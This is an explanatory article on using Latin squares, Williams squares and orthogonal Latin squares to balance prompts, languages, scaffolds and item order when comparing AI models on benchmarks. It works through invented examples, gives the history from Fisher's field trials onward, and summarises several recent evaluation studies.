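# Latin squares and orthogonal arrays for comparing AI models across prompts, languages, scaffolds and seeds

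## What can disturb a comparison between AI models

Latin squares and orthogonal arrays are plans for experiments that set, before any measurement, which of the things being compared will be tested under which circumstances. They belong to a field called the design of experiments, which developed in agriculture. The statistician R. A. Fisher gave the subject its first major systematic discussion in 1926, for field trials (Cox and Reid, 2000, *The Theory of the Design of Experiments*). AI researchers now use such plans too.

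An AI model here means a large language model, the kind of system used in chatbots and programming tools. People choosing between models compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A benchmark score depends on how the test was run as well as on the model.

The prompt, which is the text that gives the model its question and instructions, can disturb a comparison. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, tested 12 models on the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 settings, which differed in the order of the answer options, the format of the prompt and the method of reading off the answer. One model, gemma4-31b, scored 31 percent under one setting and 89 percent under another. The method of reading off the answer affected the scores more than the format or the order did.

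Models that carry out long tasks also need a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a control loop. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, three models each ran in three scaffolds. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for one model and 7.5 points for another. Scores can also vary when the setup stays the same. A model generates text partly by random choices, which a number called the sampling seed fixes. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one model's score on 15 tasks rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks, in a full rerun under an identical configuration. *MARO* (2026) notes that outputs vary from run to run even under settings meant to make them deterministic.

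### Sixteen runs out of sixty-four

Suppose a developer wants to compare four versions of a model, A to D, across four prompt wordings and four languages. Testing every version with every prompt in every language would take 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 runs, but the budget allows only 16.

All the scores below are invented. Averaged over the sixteen combinations of prompt and language, version A scores 70, B 68, C 66 and D 64. The benchmark's difficulty varies by language. English adds 6 points to any version's score, Spanish adds 2, Hindi subtracts 2 and Swahili subtracts 6. The prompts have smaller effects of +3, +1, −1 and −3 points.

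Four colleagues now divide the work. Each tests one version with all four prompts, in the language they know best. The plan looks fair because every version gets four runs, one with each prompt.

| Version | Average over all 16 combinations | Language of its four runs | Average of its four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | Swahili | 64 |
| B | 68 | Hindi | 66 |
| C | 66 | Spanish | 68 |
| D | 64 | English | 70 |

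The ranking is exactly reversed. No analysis of these sixteen results can correct it, because version and language always change together. A benchmark ten times as long would only measure the misleading averages more precisely.

Such mistakes also occur in real comparisons. *Row-Column Designs*, a textbook chapter, describes a tasting in which eight judges each try four wines. Every judge tastes every wine, so a harsh judge doesn't put any one wine at a disadvantage. But seven of the eight taste wine 4 first or second, and by the last glass the judges may have become more generous from drinking or harsher from boredom. Wine 4's scores may therefore partly reflect when it was tasted. Public AI leaderboards have the same problem on a larger scale. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) collects 168 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, and finds that 93 of the 111 models appear in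 only one scaffold each. When two such models use different scaffolds, the gap between their scores could come from the models or the scaffolds.

### Main effects and interactions

The *treatment* is what the experiment compares, here the model version. A *nuisance factor* affects the score but is not under study. *Randomized block designs*, a page in the handbook of the US standards institute NIST, gives the operator, the time of day and the room temperature as industrial examples. In the sixteen-run example, the nuisance factors are prompt and language. Each value of a factor is a *level*, so Hindi is one level of language. A *condition* is one combination of levels of the nuisance factors, such as prompt 2 in Hindi. A *run* is one model evaluated once under one condition.

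The *main effect* of a level is its average score across the levels of the other factors, minus the overall average. The overall average in the example is 67, so version A, which averages 70, has a main effect of +3, and Swahili, which averages 61, has a main effect of −6. The invented scores are *additive*, meaning that the score in each of the 64 cells is the overall average plus the main effects of its levels. Version A with prompt 1 in Swahili therefore scores 67 + 3 + 3 − 6 = 67.

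Real scores may also contain an *interaction*, the part that depends on a particular combination of levels and that the main effects do not explain. The next table, again with invented numbers, shows models X and Y with two prompts.

| | X, additive | Y, additive | X, with interaction | Y, with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 68 | 66 | 70 | 64 |
| Prompt 2 | 62 | 60 | 60 | 62 |
| Average | 65 | 63 | 65 | 63 |

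In the additive case, X leads by 2 points with either prompt. In the non-additive case, X leads by 6 with prompt 1 and trails by 2 with prompt 2. The model and prompt averages are the same in both cases, so anyone who sees only the averages cannot tell the cases apart. The interaction is the difference between the actual score and the score the main effects predict. The overall average is 64, X has a main effect of +1 and prompt 1 has a main effect of +3, so the predicted score for X with prompt 1 is 68. The actual score in the non-additive case is 70, so the interaction is 2 points.

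Statisticians call a reversal of this sort a crossover interaction. *Factorial Treatment Structure*, another textbook chapter, describes a South African trial of five cowpea varieties under three methods of cultivation. One method gave the best yield for two varieties and the worst for the other three, so the best method depends on the variety.

When *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) repeated a forced-choice test with the items translated into English, the models' answer profiles shifted noticeably, but the two Anthropic models at the centre of the study, Opus and Haiku, kept their order. In *Instance-level Randomization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) changed the worked examples that precede a question in the prompt and found that different models' scores were only weakly correlated across these changes. For one pair, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-72B, examples that raised one model's score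 tended to lower the other's.

Many interactions are milder than a crossover, and some come from the scale of measurement. Cox and Reid point out that additivity depends on the form of the response. Effects that multiply, for example, become additive after taking logarithms. Percent correct is an awkward scale for adding effects near the top, because a prompt that raises one model's score from 60 to 70 percent cannot add 10 points to a score of 95.

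### Holding constant, balancing and randomising

An evaluator who reports having "controlled for" the prompt may have held it constant, assigned it at random or balanced it across the models. The NIST page illustrates all three methods with an experiment that compares four dosages of an implant material on silicon wafers, using three wafers for each dosage. The wafers go through a furnace, and conditions vary from run to run. Ideally, all twelve wafers would share one run, which would hold this nuisance factor constant. But production wafers have priority, so only a few experimental wafers fit in at a time. The engineers could send the wafers through one by one in random order, but this would add the furnace's variation to the error of every measurement. Or they could balance the dosages across three runs by putting one wafer of each dosage in every run, which NIST calls blocking.

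For the four model versions, *holding constant* could mean using prompt 1 in English throughout. No version then gains from an easier language, but the comparison doesn't show whether the ranking would be the same in Hindi or with prompt 3. Cox and Reid make the same point about advice to farmers, where a very precise result from one kind of soil and weather may be of little use elsewhere. Similarly, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), fixed seeds give precise estimates for one arbitrary configuration, although the benchmark was meant to represent a range of them.

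*Balancing* lets the factor vary but makes each of its levels occur equally often with each treatment. If every version runs once in every language, the language effects of +6, +2, −2 and −6 sum to zero for each version, and the averages 70, 68, 66 and 64 reappear. Sixteen runs are enough to balance prompts and languages at once. Balancing cancels only main effects, and only those of factors included in the plan; the wine tasting balanced the judges but not the order. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), which rotates a panel of AI judges over the answers they grade, acknowledges the limit to main effects. Rotation cancels each judge's average leniency or severity, but a judge's particular reaction to a particular scenario stays in the residual error.

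*Randomising* means letting chance decide which condition goes with which model. Cox and Reid insist on an objective device for this, because an allocation that only looks haphazard to the investigator can still be biased. Randomising also protects against factors nobody has listed, but only on average over many possible draws, and the evaluator gets one. Suppose the evaluator draws four of the sixteen conditions for each version in the example, independently of the others. The effect of a condition on the score has a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 5 points. The standard deviation is about 2.2 for an average of four conditions and about 3.2 for the difference between two versions, which is more than the true gap of 2 between A and B. B would finish ahead of A in roughly one draw out of four.

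*Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality in language models, drew ten prompts at random from 125 possible ones for each combination of language and topic. The possible prompts covered five aspects of each topic, but all five appeared in the draws for only 124 of the 224 combinations. Adjusting for aspect hardly changed the results, so the uneven coverage did little harm in this study.

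Evaluators can also combine these remedies. NIST's general rule is "Block what you can, randomize what you cannot", and an evaluator can fix the scaffold, balance the languages and randomize the seeds.

### A plot of land and a benchmark question

The classical theory assumes that each experimental unit receives one treatment and yields one response. The theory also includes the unit's responses to the other treatments, which nobody can observe and which Cox and Reid call counterfactual. A farmer who sows barley on a plot this spring can't find out what oats would have yielded there this spring. The farmer therefore has to grow different crops on different land, and a balanced plan helps avoid mistaking the effect of better land for the effect of a better crop.

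An evaluator can put the same benchmark question to model versions A, B, C and D, because asking it does not use it up. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes running cases in separate calls that retain nothing from earlier cases, and pairing the models on the same cases in the analysis. A hard question then lowers every model's score, so its difficulty largely cancels out of the differences between them.

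Sixteen runs are enough to test all four versions under the same four conditions, and if the scores are additive, the effects of those conditions cancel exactly in every comparison. The farmer's original reason for spreading treatments over different plots therefore no longer applies. But the evaluator still can't afford all 64 runs, and sixteen runs could instead cover all sixteen conditions, with one version in each. Part of the dispute over Latin squares in AI evaluation is about whether that wider coverage is worth giving up the direct comparison.

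For some factors, such as the position of items within a prompt, a study can balance the factor with a Latin square and still give every model the same conditions. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used a Latin square to vary the order of ten therapeutic frameworks in the prompt, then gave every model the same set of orders. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) did the same with four answer options in four versions of a question.

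### Five positions

Some researchers favour balance, meaning that every model runs equally often at every level of each nuisance factor. A Latin square achieves this for two such factors by placing each model once in every row and once in every column. Others run the models under shared conditions, with the same random draws where possible, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends. Li and colleagues prefer to draw a fresh random setting for every question and average over several such runs. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies to language models an approach from educational and psychological testing, which treats the prompts and runs in a study as a sample from a larger set and estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. For agents, some evaluators run every model in the same reference scaffold, such as mini-swe-agent, so that differences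 in software are not mistaken for differences between models.

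## The case for balance: Latin squares

With sixteen runs, the developer can use a Latin square to try each of the four model versions once with every prompt and once in every language. A Latin square of order *n* is an *n* by *n* grid filled with *n* different letters so that each letter appears once in every row and once in every column. In the developer's square, the rows are prompts, the columns are languages, the letters are model versions, and each cell is one run.

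### Building a square and shuffling it

The simplest construction uses cyclic shifts. The evaluator writes A, B, C, D in the first row and fills each later row by shifting the row above one place to the right and moving the last letter to the front. The evaluator then shuffles the rows, shuffles the columns, and relabels the letters at random. The table shows these steps for one square. The rows are shuffled into the order 3, 1, 4, 2 and the columns into the order 2, 4, 1, 3. Then A becomes C, B becomes A, C becomes D and D becomes B.

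| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic square | ABCD | DABC | CDAB | BCDA |
| Rows shuffled | CDAB | ABCD | BCDA | DABC |
| Columns shuffled | DBCA | BDAC | CABD | ACDB |
| Letters shuffled | BADC | ABCD | DCAB | CDBA |

The shuffling matters because the letters of a cyclic square run along diagonals, and something that affects the scores may also run along a diagonal. Suppose there are typos in prompt 1 in English, prompt 2 in Spanish, prompt 3 in Hindi and prompt 4 in Swahili. Version A gets all four faulty texts in the cyclic square, while A and B get two each in the shuffled one. Another shuffle would distribute them differently, but no version is more likely than the others to get them.

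Bailey's lecture *Latin squares* (2019) gives two conditions for a valid shuffle. Every cell must be equally likely to receive each letter, which keeps the comparison of treatments unbiased. Two cells in different rows and different columns must also have the right chance of receiving the same letter, which is one in three for a 4 by 4 square. This keeps the estimate of the error unbiased. Putting the rows and columns in independent random orders meets both conditions, and Bailey calls this the standard method.

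Shuffling the letters as well does no harm and makes more squares possible. By Bailey's counts, 432 of the 576 Latin squares of order 4 are rearrangements of the cyclic square, and the other 144 come from a different starting square.

### Why prompt and language effects cancel

The analysis rests on a formula for how each score arises:

*y* = *μ* + *r* + *c* + *t* + *e*

Here *μ* is the overall average, *r* is the effect of the row (the prompt), *c* is the effect of the column (the language) and *t* is the effect of the treatment (the model version). The error, *e*, covers everything else that affects the score of a single run, such as the sampling seed. The errors are independent, with mean zero and variance σ².

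The formula assumes additivity, meaning that version A has the same advantage over version B with every prompt and in every language. According to *Latin squares* (Bailey, 2018), an earlier version of the lecture, Fisher relied on this assumption but rarely wrote it down. The statistician Jerzy Neyman did not assume additivity, and in 1935 he quarrelled with Fisher over whether Latin squares give biased results.

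Version A runs once with each prompt and once in each language. The average of its four scores is therefore the sum of *μ*, A's own effect, the average of the four prompt effects, the average of the four language effects, and the average of four errors. Version B's average contains the same *μ* and the same prompt and language averages, so subtracting one version's average from the other's leaves the difference between their effects plus the difference between their average errors. The evaluator doesn't need to know whether Swahili is harder than English, or by how much.

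An average of *n* independent errors has a variance of σ²/*n*, so the difference between two versions' averages has a variance of 2σ²/*n*. With four runs per version, this is σ²/2, the same as if all the prompts and languages were equally hard.

To use this formula, the evaluator needs to estimate σ² from the variation that prompts, languages and versions don't explain. The number of independent pieces of information behind such an estimate is its *degrees of freedom*. An *n* by *n* square gives *n*² scores. Estimating the overall average uses up one degree of freedom, and the rows, the columns and the letters use up *n* − 1 each. That leaves *n*² − 1 − 3(*n* − 1) = (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) for the error. *Latin Squares in Practice and in Theory I* works through a 5 by 5 square, whose 25 residuals must satisfy 13 constraints, which leaves 12 degrees of freedom. A 4 by 4 square leaves 6 and a 3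 by 3 square only 2. A single 2 by 2 square leaves none, so it gives no estimate of the error.

### Sixteen scores, worked through

The next table shows invented scores for the shuffled square. They use the same true effects as the developer's example in the previous section, plus a random error of up to 3 points in each run.

| | English | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
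| Prompt 1 | B 79 | A 77 | D 64 | C 62 | 70.5 |
| Prompt 2 | A 76 | B 74 | C 65 | D 59 | 68.5 |
| Prompt 3 | D 68 | C 68 | A 65 | B 61 | 65.5 |
| Prompt 4 | C 71 | D 63 | B 64 | A 64 | 65.5 |
| Average | 73.5 | 70.5 | 64.5 | 61.5 | 67.5 |

Version A scored 77, 76, 65 and 64, an average of 70.5. B, C and D averaged 69.5, 66.5 and 63.5. The true values are 70, 68, 66 and 64, so the square ranks the versions correctly. The same number of runs reversed the order when each colleague tested one version in one language.

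Subtracting the overall average of 67.5 gives estimated effects of +3, +2, −1 and −4 for the versions, +3, +1, −2 and −2 for the prompts, and +6, +3, −3 and −6 for the languages. Adding the relevant effects to the overall average gives a predicted score for each cell. For version B with prompt 1 in English, the prediction is 67.5 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 78.5. The actual score was 79, so the residual is 0.5.

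An analysis of variance divides the total variation among these sources. Each version has four runs, so the sum of squares for versions is four times the sum of their squared effects, or 4 × (9 + 4 + 1 + 16) = 120. The same calculation gives the sums of squares for prompts and languages. The sum of squares for error is the sum of the sixteen squared residuals. Dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom gives a *mean square*, and the error mean square estimates σ².

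| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Ratio to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 72 | 3 | 24 | 12 |
| Languages | 360 | 3 | 120 | 60 |
| Model versions | 120 | 3 | 40 | 20 |
| Error | 12 | 6 | 2 | |
| Total | 564 | 15 | | |

If the four versions were equally good, the ratio for versions would usually be near 1, and it would exceed 4.76 only one time in twenty. The actual ratio is 20, so the versions almost certainly differ.

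The table also shows which versions differ significantly. With an error mean square of 2, the variance of a difference between two versions is 2 × 2/4 = 1, so its standard error is 1 point. At 6 degrees of freedom, a difference must exceed 2.45 standard errors, or 2.45 points, to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. B's lead of 3 points over C and C's lead of 3 points over D are both significant. A's lead of 1 point over B isn't, so the developer would need more runs to choose between those two.

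Most of this precision comes from removing the effects of prompts and languages. An analysis that ignored the rows and columns would count their variation as error. The error sum of squares would then be 444 on 12 degrees of freedom, giving a mean square of 37 and a standard error of 4.3 points. The ratio for versions would fall to about 1.1, and even the gap of 7 points between A and D could be due to chance.

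A single 4 by 4 square leaves only six degrees of freedom for estimating the error. This makes the estimate unreliable, so the threshold is 2.45 standard errors rather than the 1.96 used in large experiments. Evaluators can get a more reliable estimate by using several squares. For a tasting of four wines by eight judges, *Row-Column Designs* puts two 4 by 4 squares side by side, with judges as columns and tasting order as rows, then shuffles all eight columns together. Every judge tastes every wine, and each wine appears twice in each position in the tasting order. This plan leaves 18 degrees of freedom for error. The developer could do the same with four prompts and eight languages, which would take 32 runs.

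### How the square became standard in field trials

Farmers and brewers used such layouts before statisticians had a theory of them. In 1790 the *Annals of Agriculture* reported an experiment in which François Cretté de Palluel fattened sixteen sheep on four diets. The sheep were of four breeds and were slaughtered on four dates. Bailey's reconstruction shows that each diet occurred once with each breed and once on each date. In 1912 and 1913 W. S. Gosset, a chemist at the Guinness brewery, and the maltster E. S. Beaven compared eight varieties of barley in a layout with many of the properties of a Latin square, according to the American Mathematical Society.

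Fisher joined Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station, in 1919 and was working on Latin squares by 1924. The design suited fields well. In a 1938 letter, which Bailey quotes, Fisher explained that farm work on a given field had for centuries followed one of two directions, so streaks of fertility and weeds tended to run along the rows and columns.

In *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, Fisher (1925) used old data to demonstrate the gain from a Latin square. Mercer and Hall had weighed the mangolds, a root crop, from 25 identically treated plots. Fisher assigned five imaginary treatments to these plots in a Latin square. Removing the differences between rows and between columns cut the error mean square to less than half, which by Fisher's reckoning more than doubled the value of the experiment.

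Agricultural stations in Ireland and Denmark had already used squares with a regular pattern. Fisher's innovation was to choose the square at random, and in *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926) he wanted to reserve the name "Latin square" for random squares. According to a note on that paper, experimenters had confused making a trial more precise with obtaining a valid estimate of its error. A regular pattern can do the first without the second. The 1925 book gives an example of twenty strips of land with five treatments in the order ABCDE, EDCBA, ABCDE, EDCBA. On that field, this order would have produced smaller errors than a random one, but the experimenter would have had no trustworthy estimate of their size.

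Gosset disagreed and defended systematic layouts until his death in 1937. The dispute centred on a layout in which two varieties were sown in alternating strips. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, sides with Gosset on this layout, judging that its gain in precision outweighed its theoretical fault.

In 1926 Fisher could not yet name an experiment that had succeeded by following his methods, but they spread quickly. Rothamsted offered to supply experimenters with random squares, and in 1929 Fisher designed a square for a forestry trial on a Welsh hillside. His junior colleague Frank Yates treated the randomisation more fully in *The formation of Latin squares for use in field experiments* (1933). In *Incomplete Randomized Blocks* (1936), Yates wrote that most biological workers probably knew the Latin square design. In 1938 he and Fisher published a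 book of tables from which anyone could copy a square.

Speed reports that by 1990 more flexible, computer-generated row-and-column plans were replacing Latin squares in field trials. A square needs as many rows and as many columns as treatments, or multiples of that number, so an evaluator with eleven models, four languages and six prompts can't build one. Speed's more basic criticism is that Fisher's designs reduce the error within one trial, which is often far smaller than the variation between years or places. Similarly, a square can make a comparison on one benchmark very precise without showing how the models would compare on another.

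### One slot, one treatment

Every model can answer the same benchmark question, but other parts of an AI evaluation can take only one treatment at a time, just as a plot of land can grow only one crop at a time. Only one item can be first in a list, a human rater can spend Monday morning on only one model's answers, and a person can solve a problem for the first time only once. No budget would let the evaluator give the same slot to every treatment, so the classical argument for the Latin square applies in full.

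An exercise in *Row-Column Designs* applies this to raters. An office has one week to choose among five word processors. It has fifteen typists, and each needs at least a day with a program to judge it. The solution is to place three 5 by 5 Latin squares side by side, with days as rows and typists as columns. Every typist tries all five programs, and three typists use each program on each day, so harsh markers and Friday tiredness can't put any program at a disadvantage. An evaluator who pays people to compare five chatbots could use the same plan.

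*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) asked whether people and AI models are better at solving math problems or at grading solutions. The four tasks were solving a problem, grading a sound solution, grading one with flawed reasoning but the right answer, and grading one with flawed reasoning and a wrong answer. People could see each problem only once, because someone who has just solved a problem knows the answer and will grade a solution to it differently. But if each task always used its own set of problems, an easy set could make its task look easy.

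The researchers divided 60 problems into four buckets of 15 and wrote four versions of the test. The design is a Latin square with versions as rows, buckets as columns and tasks as letters. Each version uses a different bucket for each of its four tasks, and across the versions every bucket supplies problems for every task. Survey software randomly assigned each of the 195 participants to a version, and each person solved three problems and graded nine solutions. Half of the participants solved first and half graded first, so that tiredness would not affect one kind of work more than the other.

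People solved 80.8 percent of the problems and correctly judged 74.5 percent of the solutions that had the right answer but flawed reasoning, a gap of 6.3 points. The gap was much larger for the nine models. All of them solved at least 94.7 percent of the problems, but they correctly judged between 25.2 percent (OpenAI's o1) and 83.4 percent (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5) of such solutions.

The Latin square helps compare people's performance across the four tasks, though the balance isn't perfect because 195 people can't be divided into four equal groups. It doesn't help compare people with models. The participants worked only on elementary-level problems, while the models' overall scores include harder ones.

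### Balancing what comes immediately before

A Latin square with sequences as rows and positions as columns puts every item in every position once, but it does not control which item each one follows. In the cyclic square, A comes immediately before B in three of the four rows, and C never comes immediately before B. If A is an excellent answer that makes the next one look poor, B will look worse than it should in those three rows. Experimenters call this influence of one item on the next a residual or carry-over effect. *Efficiency Resulting from the Use of Balanced Designs* (1938) discusses treatments given to children over three school terms, and warns that one such plan allows no proper assessment of residual effects.

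The usual remedy is a Williams square, after the statistician E. J. Williams. Each item still appears once in every position, and each item also comes immediately before every other item exactly once. For four items the sequences are:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Sequence 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Sequence 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Sequence 4 | D | A | C | B |

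Each of the twelve possible ordered pairs of different letters appears once as neighbours in this table. If the letters are numbered 0 to 3 and counted in a circle, so that 0 follows 3, sequence 1 becomes 0, 1, 3, 2. Its steps are 1, 2 and 3 places forward, which are all the possible steps. Each later sequence replaces every letter in the previous one with the next letter in the circle, so over the four sequences each step starts once from each letter.

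This construction fails for an odd number of items. With five items, the steps would be 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10. Moving ten places around a circle of five leads back to the start, so the last item would repeat the first. Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, therefore uses *n* sequences when *n* is even and 2*n* when it is odd. For three items, this means all six possible orders. *Change-over designs* (1970), a survey of such plans, gives the same rule in terms of squares. Any number of squares works when *n* is even, but the number of squares must be even when *n* is odd.

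These squares balance only the effect of the immediately preceding item. Williams also describes plans that balance the effects of all earlier items, provided that those effects do not interact. When *n* is a prime or a power of a prime, these plans need *n*(*n* − 1) sequences, so four items need 12.

*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, a study from August 2026, used a Williams square of order ten. Each model received vignettes, which were short descriptions of psychotherapy patients, and wrote an interpretation of each from the point of view of a clinical supervisor. The prompt let the model choose from a list of ten therapeutic frameworks, such as cognitive-behavioural or psychodynamic therapy. Only the order of this list changed in the instructions from run to run. Ten orders, three replicates of each and fifteen vignettes make 450 runs per model. For every vignette, each framework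 therefore appeared in each position three times and directly followed every other framework three times.

The study measured how much the models' interpretations differed. With a single fixed list, a shared tendency to choose the first option could have looked like professional agreement. The study used balanced orders, so no framework held the early positions more often than any other. The sixteen models together still produced the equivalent of only 1.69 distinct interpretations per case, on a scale from 1 to 16, compared with 1.43 for one model rerun on the same case. A preference for early positions is therefore unlikely to explain the similarity.

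All the models received the frameworks in the same orders, so any set of orders would have kept the comparison between models fair. The Latin square was meant to keep the effect of a framework's position from being mistaken for a preference for that framework.

### The size of the bias without counterbalancing

Counterbalancing means spreading items evenly over positions or roles. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) tried to measure how much difference it makes. Fitch gave Google's Gemma 4-e4b two short documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall" for managing a project, and asked it which to use. One document had a label such as "Official Guideline" and the other a label such as "Team Update".

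Three things can push the model towards "Waterfall": a general preference for that word, the label on the document that recommends it, and that document's position. Fitch ran each pair of words in four versions, combining both document orders with both assignments of words to labels. This fully crosses two factors rather than using a Latin square, but the cancellation works in the same way. "Waterfall" has the "Team Update" label in two versions and the "Official Guideline" label in the other two. Subtracting the average for one label from the average for the other removes any preference for the word itself. Many evaluators swap only the order of the documents. This balances position, but "Waterfall" always has the same label, so a preference for the word could be mistaken for trust in team updates.

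In the condition Fitch considers cleanest, the label and matching wording shifted the answer by 1.054 nats, and position shifted it by 0.265 nats in favour of the first document. A shift of 1 nat, a unit of log odds, multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In pilot tests without counterbalancing, the model's bias towards certain words produced an artificial swing of 1.58 nats, which multiplies the odds by almost five. Fitch describes this swing as six times the effect of position.

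The pilot is weak evidence. Fitch says that the data "did not meet our publication standards" and do not support the study's main claims. The factor of six also seems too high. The 0.265 is a half-effect, measured from a neutral midpoint to one extreme, so the full swing between the first and last positions is twice that. If 1.58 nats is a full swing, as Fitch's wording suggests, the ratio should be about three.

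In the cleanest condition of the main experiment, by contrast, counterbalancing made almost no difference to the average result. Fitch had chosen pairs of words that seemed interchangeable, and across the 13 pairs the average preference for one word over the other was only 0.003 nats. Running just the two versions in which "Waterfall" and its counterparts carried the "Team Update" label would have given an average label effect of 1.057 nats instead of 1.054. However, the evaluator could know this only after running all four versions.

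Position effects are harder to control through the choice of materials. The model favoured the first document in all ten conditions of the experiment, but the half-effect ranged from 0.172 to 0.884 nats depending on how Fitch worded the documents. An evaluator who measured this bias with one wording and subtracted it from results with another could get the correction wrong by a factor of five. Running both orders with every wording removes the average position effect for that wording, whatever its size.

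## Balancing more factors: orthogonal Latin squares and orthogonal arrays

A single Latin square balances two nuisance factors. The developer from the earlier examples now wants to balance a third, the scaffold, and can run each of the four model versions in any of four scaffolds. Testing every combination of version, prompt, language and scaffold would take 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 runs. The developer can balance all three factors in sixteen runs by laying a second Latin square over the first.

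### Laying one square over another

In the table, which follows an example from Bailey's 2019 lecture, Latin letters stand for model versions and Greek letters for scaffolds.

| | English | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | A α | B β | C γ | D δ |
| Prompt 2 | B γ | A δ | D α | C β |
| Prompt 3 | C δ | D γ | A β | B α |
| Prompt 4 | D β | C α | B δ | A γ |

The Greek letters also form a Latin square, so each scaffold appears once with every prompt and once in every language. Each scaffold also appears once with every version. Two Latin squares of the same order are *orthogonal* if laying one over the other pairs each letter of the first with each letter of the second exactly once.

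Scaffold effects then cancel in the same way as prompt and language effects. Suppose scaffolds α, β, γ and δ add 4, 1, −1 and −4 points, and the other true effects are as before. Without random errors, version A scores 83, 69, 68 and 60, which average to its true value of 70.

Not every Latin square has an orthogonal partner. The shuffled square that the developer used earlier has none, because it comes from the cyclic square. Number the rows, columns and letters of the cyclic square from 0 to 3. The letter in each cell is the column number minus the row number, wrapping around so that −1 becomes 3 and 4 becomes 0. Each scaffold must occupy four cells that lie in different rows and different columns and contain four different letters, one for each version. The row numbers and column numbers of these cells have the same sum, so their letters must add up to 0 after wrapping around. But four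 different letters add up to 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, which wraps around to 2. No four cells can therefore meet all the requirements, and shuffling the square doesn't change that. The developer has to start from one of the 144 squares of order 4 that are not rearrangements of the cyclic one.

Copeland and Nelson (2000), in *Latin Squares and Two-Level Fractional Factorial Designs*, give another reason not to pick a square entirely at random. Treating each four-level factor as a pair of on–off factors simplifies the analysis, but only one of the standard squares (those with their first row and first column in alphabetical order) keeps all the resulting comparisons orthogonal.

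The developer can still shuffle the rows and columns of the combined plan, as long as each shuffle moves both squares together. Bailey recalls a book cover that was meant to show three orthogonal squares of order 5 as numbers, colours and fonts. The publisher's art department had randomised its first version in a way that stopped the colours and fonts from forming Latin squares.

### The cost in degrees of freedom

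Every additional factor with *n* levels takes *n* − 1 degrees of freedom away from the error. With *m* orthogonal squares there are *m* + 2 factors, counting the rows and columns, so the error keeps

*n*² − 1 − (*m* + 2)(*n* − 1) = (*n* − 1)(*n* − 1 − *m*).

| Order | One square | Two squares | Three squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | impossible |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 | 30 | 24 | 18 |

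The second square cuts the error degrees of freedom in the developer's plan from six to three, so a difference between two versions must exceed 3.18 standard errors to be significant, up from 2.45. If the standard error were again 1 point, B's 3-point lead over C would no longer be significant. A second shuffled copy of the plan would bring the total to 32 runs and leave 19 degrees of freedom for error.

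A pair of orthogonal 3 by 3 Latin squares leaves no degrees of freedom for estimating error. The effects of the four factors can fit any nine scores perfectly, so the analysis estimates those effects but can't show how reliable the estimates are. An evaluator can repeat some runs with new sampling seeds, but the repeats show only how much scores vary under the same conditions.

The developer could also balance the scaffolds without a second square by tying each scaffold to one language, so that English always runs in scaffold α, Spanish in β, and so on. Every version still meets every scaffold once, and the error keeps its six degrees of freedom. But nobody could then separate the effect of a language from the effect of its scaffold. Yu, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments*, describe an extreme case in which any number of context factors switch together.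 If scores are additive, the second square has no advantage over tying for comparing versions. It is worth using if the developer wants to know how much the scaffolds matter, or wants to test all sixteen pairs of language and scaffold instead of four.

### Which sizes allow orthogonal squares

In 1782 Leonhard Euler asked for which orders a pair of orthogonal squares exists. He called such a pair a Graeco-Latin square, and Bailey thinks the name "Latin square" came from this term. A pair is easy to construct for any odd order *n*. In row *i* and column *j*, one square has *i* + *j* and the other has *i* + 2*j*, both modulo *n*. Pairs also exist for every order divisible by 4.

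Euler couldn't find a pair for order 6 or order 10, and he conjectured that none exists for any even order not divisible by 4. This is obviously true for order 2. Gaston Tarry confirmed it for order 6 in 1900 by dividing the squares into 17 families and checking them by hand. For larger orders Euler was wrong. In 1959 R. C. Bose and S. S. Shrikhande found a pair of order 22, and E. T. Parker found one of order 10. The *New York Times* reported the news that April, and in 1960 the three mathematicians proved that a pair exists for every order except 2 and 6. (Order 1, with a single cell, is a trivial case.)

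An evaluator with six models, six prompts, six languages and six scaffolds therefore can't balance them all in 36 runs. Five of each can be balanced in 25 runs, and seven of each in 49.

The formula for the degrees of freedom also limits the number of squares. The error can't have negative degrees of freedom, so a set of mutually orthogonal squares, in which every pair is orthogonal, has at most *n* − 1 members. Sets of this size exist whenever *n* is a prime or a power of a prime, such as 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 or 9. Fisher and Yates printed full sets for these six orders in their 1938 tables.

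The statistician L. C. H. Tippett described an industrial use of such a set in 1934. A cotton mill had five spindles, each made of four components, and one spindle was producing defective yarn. His plan used three orthogonal squares of order 5 to recombine the components over five periods. Across the 25 assemblies, each component worked exactly once with every component of the other three types, so a faulty component could be identified because every spindle containing it would produce defective yarn.

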